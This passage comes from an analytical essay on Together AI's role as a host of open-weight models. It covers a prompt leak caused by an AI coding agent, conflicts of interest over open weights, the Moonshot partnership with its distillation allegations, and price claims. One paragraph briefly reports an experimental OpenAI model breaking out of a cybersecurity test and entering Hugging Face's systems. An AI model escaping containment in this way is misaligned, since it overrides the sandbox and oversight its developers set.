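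European law leaves a similar gap. The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a very capable general-purpose model to evaluate it and reduce serious risks. The provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market. A host that serves someone else's model unchanged usually isn't its provider, though a host that heavily modifies a model can become the provider of the new version.

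### The leaked prompts

The one widely reported failure of Together AI's own safeguards involved its customers' privacy, and there is no sign that anyone used a model to cause harm. The failure is relevant to Prakash's promise that customers have "complete control" over their data.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together AI had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July 2026. The samples came from requests to three Chinese models, MiniMax M3, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, and the company kept them in a private repository. An AI coding agent working on one of the company's public software projects later published a credential that gave access to the repository. Automated scanning caught the mistake and the company reversed it, but an intruder had already used the credential to download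 the samples.

The intruder then searched the prompts for passwords and keys to other services and tried them, including five decoys. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the security company Dragos had sent AI services about two million prompts containing fake credentials, so that any attempt to use one would reveal which prompt someone had read.

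Together AI said it had no reason to believe the intruder had passed the data on, and that it understood the samples had since been deleted. It hired outside investigators and was still reviewing what the prompts contained. Prakash apologised and said the company remained committed to better security. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, reported a second incident that month, at Together AI's rival Fireworks AI.

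Before the leak, customers had to opt in to zero data retention. Under the terms, the company promises those who opt in that it won't keep their prompts longer than it takes to process them. The terms also bar customers from sending any financial or medical information, and neither side owes the other confidentiality unless they agree to it in writing. "Complete control" was an overstatement for everyone except large customers, who can negotiate better terms.

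After the leak, Together AI made zero retention the default for new accounts. This protects privacy but makes misuse harder to investigate. A filter can still check each prompt as it arrives, but the company can't go back over a month of requests to see what a suspicious customer was building. Critics who want hosts both to protect customers' data and to police it have partly conflicting demands.

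### The case for leaving it to others

Neither Prakash nor his company appears to have answered the complaint about testing. The closest either comes to a position is the company's contract, which makes customers responsible for their use of the service. AI Power Grid, a much smaller service, puts the same idea more bluntly in its *Use and Privacy Policy*, where it accepts "no responsibility for the content generated by users" and then lists things users may not do.

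The general defence is that hosts are infrastructure, like a web host or an electricity company. Every copy of a model's weights is the same, so 16 hosts would waste effort by repeating tests the developer could do once. Customers know their own purposes, and a host that guesses at them will often guess wrong.

In the summer of 2026, for example, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, and the company turned to a Chinese open-weight model. A host with a crude filter would also have refused, leaving Hugging Face worse off.

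In the same article, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica argues more broadly that once capable models are freely available, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep similar abilities from malicious people elsewhere. The same argument can be made about restricting American hosts. It is persuasive about governments and organised criminals, who can buy their own servers, but less so about the much larger number of people who would try something harmful if it cost $15 and wouldn't if they needed five data-centre chips.

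The comparison with infrastructure works well for bare chips, where the customer chooses everything, but less well for a model that the host has selected, advertised and configured. According to Together AI's K3 guide, the model has three levels of reasoning effort, and customers on Together AI's service can also turn reasoning off. Every K3 score in the guide comes from the highest setting. Turning reasoning off may make the model's refusals more or less reliable, and the developer's safety tests may not have covered that setting. Together AI also lists some models in compressed form, such as a 4-bit version of GLM 5.1, and compression can slightly change a model's behaviour.

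A host could reasonably rely on the developer for expensive work such as testing for biological risks, provided the developer has published that work. It would take the host far less effort to check that the version it sells still refuses the requests the original model refused, and only the host can do this for every customer. Together AI has not said publicly whether it runs such checks.

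## The objection that business interest shapes the argument

On 1 July 2026 Together AI announced that it had raised $800 million at a valuation of $8.3 billion. Investors had valued it at roughly $3 billion in February 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Together AI raises 800 million dollars in Series C*). The venture arm of Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, led the round, and Nvidia took part. Together AI's revenue had reached an annual rate of $1.2 billion in the previous quarter, according to The Star, and a managing director at the Aramco fund expected the company to go public.

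Prakash prefers to measure growth in tokens, but his figures are hard to reconcile with the company's revenue. By his count, monthly tokens grew from 30 billion to more than 400 trillion in nine months, an increase of over 13,000-fold. Yet Sacra's *Together AI* estimates that annualized revenue was already about $618 million at the end of 2025, so it has only about doubled since then. In July 2026 Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for Fable (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). Even at that price, 30 billion tokens would have brought in just $1.5 million a month. Either nearly all of Together AI's income used to come from something else, such as renting out chips, or the 30 billion figure left out much of its traffic. Revenue is a better measure of what the company stands to lose.

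### What restrictions would cost the company

Together AI develops few of the models it runs, so it needs other companies to keep releasing weights. A law that stopped them would cut off its supply of new models. Its leaders therefore have a reason to stress what customers gain from open models and pass over what criminals might do with them. This objection applies to anyone who sells access to open models. Prakash's public statements fit this pattern, but that could also be because business journalists ask him about business.

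Some restrictions would hurt Together AI more than others. A ban on Chinese models would remove several of the strongest models it offers. A rule that delayed the release of weights but allowed access through approved services might help a large host, because customers couldn't run the model themselves. If self-interest were shaping the company's position, it would probably fight bans much harder than delayed release.

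Other supporters of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the open letter that Together AI signed, have the same interest. Nvidia organised the letter, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. Nvidia sells Together AI its chips and owns part of the company. Two more investors in the July round, General Catalyst and Emergence Capital, also signed, as did Together AI's rivals Baseten and Fireworks. Many of the other signatories sell chips, hosting or software that becomes more valuable when good models are free to download. Because so many signatories share this interest, the 200 signatures can't be treated as independent opinions, although the list also includes Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, whose financial interest is less obvious.

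### The partnership with Moonshot

On 29 July 2026, Together AI announced a partnership with Moonshot that made Together AI a launch platform for K3 and all of Moonshot's later open-weight models. Together AI's customers can use and fine-tune each new model from the day it is released. The announcement includes no financial terms.

Money very probably does pass between Together AI and Moonshot, however. Willison quotes a clause in K3's licence that applies to any company selling access to the model. If the company and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over twelve months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls this threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Together AI's revenue is about sixty times the threshold.

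According to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, Moonshot has also sought up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google would earn from hosting K3, and has reportedly asked other large customers for the same share. If Together AI paid that much, $4.50 of the $15 it charges for a million output tokens would go to Moonshot. This complicates Prakash's argument that open models make businesses independent, because a customer can switch hosts but every large host needs Moonshot's agreement.

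On 22 July, a week before Together AI's announcement, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable to build K3 (Reuters, *China's Moonshot tapped Anthropic's Fable for latest AI model, official says*, 2026). It also alleged that Moonshot had improperly used Nvidia chips, and threatened sanctions (Semafor, *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had named Moonshot in allegations of distillation earlier in the year (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). Moonshot denies the allegations, and Together AI's announcement doesn't mention them.

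In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), repeated the charge in more detail and said in a joint advisory that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train K3. They accused five other Chinese developers as well, including Z.ai and MiniMax, whose models Together AI also runs. According to the agencies, the companies used a grey market of proxies to get around regional restrictions and hide who was sending the requests. Two months later Together AI added Moonshot's next model, K3.1 Pro.

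The dispute is partly about property, but it also affects safety. Fable is a guarded version of Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic limits access to it. A developer who distils a closed model into an open one can pass on some of its abilities without the original's account monitoring. The agencies list software engineering and mathematics among the skills Moonshot distilled. They don't list hacking, but skill at software engineering helps with it.

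The agencies and the letter's signatories partly agree about distillation. The agencies call it "a legitimate and useful technique". The signatories oppose "sweeping restrictions" on it, but accept that governments and companies should act against "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". A large part of the complaint against Moonshot is that it broke developers' terms of use, but the signatories don't say whether that is enough to make distillation unlawful. The agencies' list of models Moonshot allegedly used is broad enough to include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download.

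A host could reasonably wait for sanctions or a court ruling before dropping a supplier that has only been accused. But the signatories' distinction between legitimate and unlawful distillation means little if they don't apply it to their own suppliers. Together AI could have said that it had asked Moonshot how it trained K3, or stated what finding would end the partnership. It doesn't appear to have done either, which could be due to commercial interest or legal caution.

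### What can be said in his defence

Prakash does not seem to have answered the charge of self-interest directly, so readers have to infer most of his defence from his record. He was publishing open-source software about two decades before he founded Together AI, which is good evidence that he didn't adopt his belief in open source to suit the business. It is weaker evidence that he judges the risks well, because a sincere believer can still avoid looking hard at the dangers of what he sells, and his early spam filter was far less dangerous than a model that can find software flaws.

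RedPajama is weaker evidence. Together AI spent money on the dataset and models, then gave them away, even to competitors. But a company that hosts models benefits from almost any good free model, since most people who want to use a large one need somewhere to run it.

The best point in his favour is that he makes the commercial case openly. In the interview reported by SiliconANGLE, he said that demand had made Together AI "a compute-bound business", meaning that the supply of chips limits how much it can sell. His commercial interest was clear to anyone listening. This answers the charge that he hides his interest, but not that he leaves out the risks. The setting also didn't encourage hard questions, because theCUBE was a paid media partner of the conference.

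Other advocates reply that closed developers have an interest too. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an essay from the research company Answer.AI, argues that companies that don't release their strongest models lose nothing from a law against releasing weights, and may gain from it because it restrains their competitors. The argument has become more pointed as open models have improved. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (November 2026), Stokel-Walker observed that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models eroded their commercial edge. Masnick criticizes Anthropic, writing in his headline that the company opposes a ban on open models but wants to ban "everything that makes them good".

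The argument has some merit. Anthropic charges more than three times as much for Fable's output as Moonshot does for K3's, and rules that kept models like K3 off the market would protect that price. But OpenAI and Google, which are also closed developers, signed the letter defending open weights, although only after people had noticed their absence. The argument also doesn't show that open models are safe. If Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to doubt its warnings, Together AI's reassurances are open to the same doubt, and the public still has to find out how dangerous the models are.

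### Checking the price claim

A financial interest is a reason to check a claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. How much it matters depends on the kind of claim. Anyone can assess the argument that depending on two suppliers is risky. But Prakash's figure for the price gap, six to sixty times, comes from his own customers, and outsiders have to trust his choice of examples.

Other people have published prices. In the table, a figure of 6 means the closed option costs six times as much as the open one. The multiples for Fable are its price of $50 per million output tokens divided by the prices Gordon gives for three Chinese models.

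| What is compared | Closed cost ÷ open cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Prakash's account of his customers | 6 to 60 | SiliconANGLE |
| Tasks that Decagon moved to Together AI | 5 to 7 | The Star |
| American and Chinese models per token, from JP Morgan | up to 50 | The Star |
| Fable and Kimi K3 ($15) | 3.3 | Gordon |
| Fable and GLM-5.2 ($4.40) | 11 | Gordon |
| Fable and DeepSeek V4 ($0.87) | 57 | Gordon |

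The top of Prakash's range matches the price gap between a leading closed model and a very cheap open one, so he didn't invent it. But those models weren't equally good. Gordon reports that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until 2027, and the model that surprised them was K3, not DeepSeek V4. The price gap between Fable and K3 is 3.3, which is below Prakash's range. Even these two aren't an exact match, because Moonshot itself admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and Fable.

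Fable is also an expensive closed model. Max Weinbach, an analyst at Creative Strategies, said that OpenAI's closed GPT 5.6 Luna was better than K3 and "still the cheapest one", according to MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. For a customer choosing between Luna and K3, Prakash would be wrong about which costs more.

Prices per token can mislead in another way, because customers pay for finished work:

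cost of a finished job = price per token × tokens per attempt × number of attempts

Suppose an open model costs one fifty-seventh as much per token but uses three times as many tokens and needs two attempts where the closed model needs one. Its price advantage falls from 57 times to 9.5 times, before counting the time someone spends checking the failed attempt. The cheaper model may do simple work just as well, in which case the saving is real. DoorDash's technology chief said in July that the company gave "lower-level work" to an earlier Kimi model.

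Decagon's figure is probably the most useful, because it describes tasks that a company actually moved to open models. Decagon, which makes customer service software, still uses closed models for part of its work, so it presumably moved the tasks that open models handle well. Its co-founder Ashwin Sreenivas is a satisfied customer, not an independent auditor, but even his estimate of one-fifth to one-seventh the cost only just reaches Prakash's lower bound.

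The claims in Together AI's own advertising are more modest than its chief executive's. *Together Link*, which promotes a way to use open models inside existing coding tools, offers to cut spending on models "by over 50%". That can be consistent with a sixfold gap in price. A company that moves 60 per cent of its spending to models that cost one-sixth as much would pay 10 per cent of its old bill for that part and 40 per cent for the rest, which halves the total. A buyer could reasonably plan on savings of that size, but might see a sixtyfold difference on the price list for one undemanding task.

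### Positions that would cost him something

People often find a speaker more credible when he says something that hurts his own business. There is no known clear example of Prakash doing this. The letter's signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but they go on to oppose restrictions, and the words aren't Prakash's. Amodei opposed a ban while acknowledging that it would protect companies like Anthropic from competition, though Masnick thinks the rules Amodei prefers would help Anthropic nearly as much.

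Prakash has had chances to take a position against his business interest. He could name an open model that Together AI declined to run because it was too dangerous, or say what test result would lead him to refuse one. He could also support the Answer.AI essay's proposal to regulate the deployment of models but not the release of their weights. Open developers could then keep publishing, but the duties would fall on hosts like Together AI, because offering a model through a paid service is deployment. Prakash doesn't appear to have endorsed that proposal or any other rule that would bind his company.
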